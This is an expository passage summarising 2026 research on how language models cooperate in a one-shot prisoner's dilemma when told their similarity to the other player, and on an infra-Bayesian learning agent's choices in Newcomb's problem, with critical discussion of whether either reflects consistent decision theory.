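In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues reported how nine language models played a one-off prisoner's dilemma when told how similar they were to the other player. The similarity score ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers collected ten decisions from each model at each score. When they did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

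| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, reaching 100% at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the players' written reasons. The players gave great weight to their own payoff and seldom mentioned the good of both. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar agents would choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. Many treated the score as the probability b that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1 and a lone cooperator gets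 0. For a player with these assumptions, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting 1, so it should cooperate when the score is above 50%. This is evidential reasoning, whereas GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it could not affect.

Other results make it doubtful that the models were applying any decision theory consistently. An agent following EDT or FDT should care whether the score helps predict how the other player will decide. Yet it made little difference which kind of test the score came from, or whether it came from a test at all. The Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were only random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and some models cooperated less when the researchers described differences instead of similarities.

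These experiments can show what makes a model cooperate and whether its stated reasons fit its choices, but not whether cooperating is rational. A model might follow FDT perfectly only because of how its developers trained it, and a causal theorist could still say it was making a mistake.

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what it does. Their agent ranks whole policies by the average reward each would earn in the worst case that the agent considers possible. It chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy α reads that policy. She forecasts one box with probability

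q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

and the expected reward is 10q + (1 − p). This rises with p when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

Aryal and colleagues say that the agent made the best choice "for the correct reason". But they had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule linking her forecast to the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about the set-up for its worst-case reasoning to address. Any program that ranked policies by the same formula would have made the same choices, and a causal theorist would ask why the agent should rank policies.

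An agent that has to learn from its rewards may do worse. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues about agents that learn the value of single acts. In problems like Newcomb's, these agents can settle only on policies whose acts still look best to an agent already following them, and they may never settle at all. Suppose such an agent usually takes one box, and an accurate predictor who reads its policy usually fills box B. The agent occasionally tries taking both boxes, which earns $1 more on average than taking one, however often the box is filled, so it learns to take both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the agent's average reward falls from nearly $10 towards $1.
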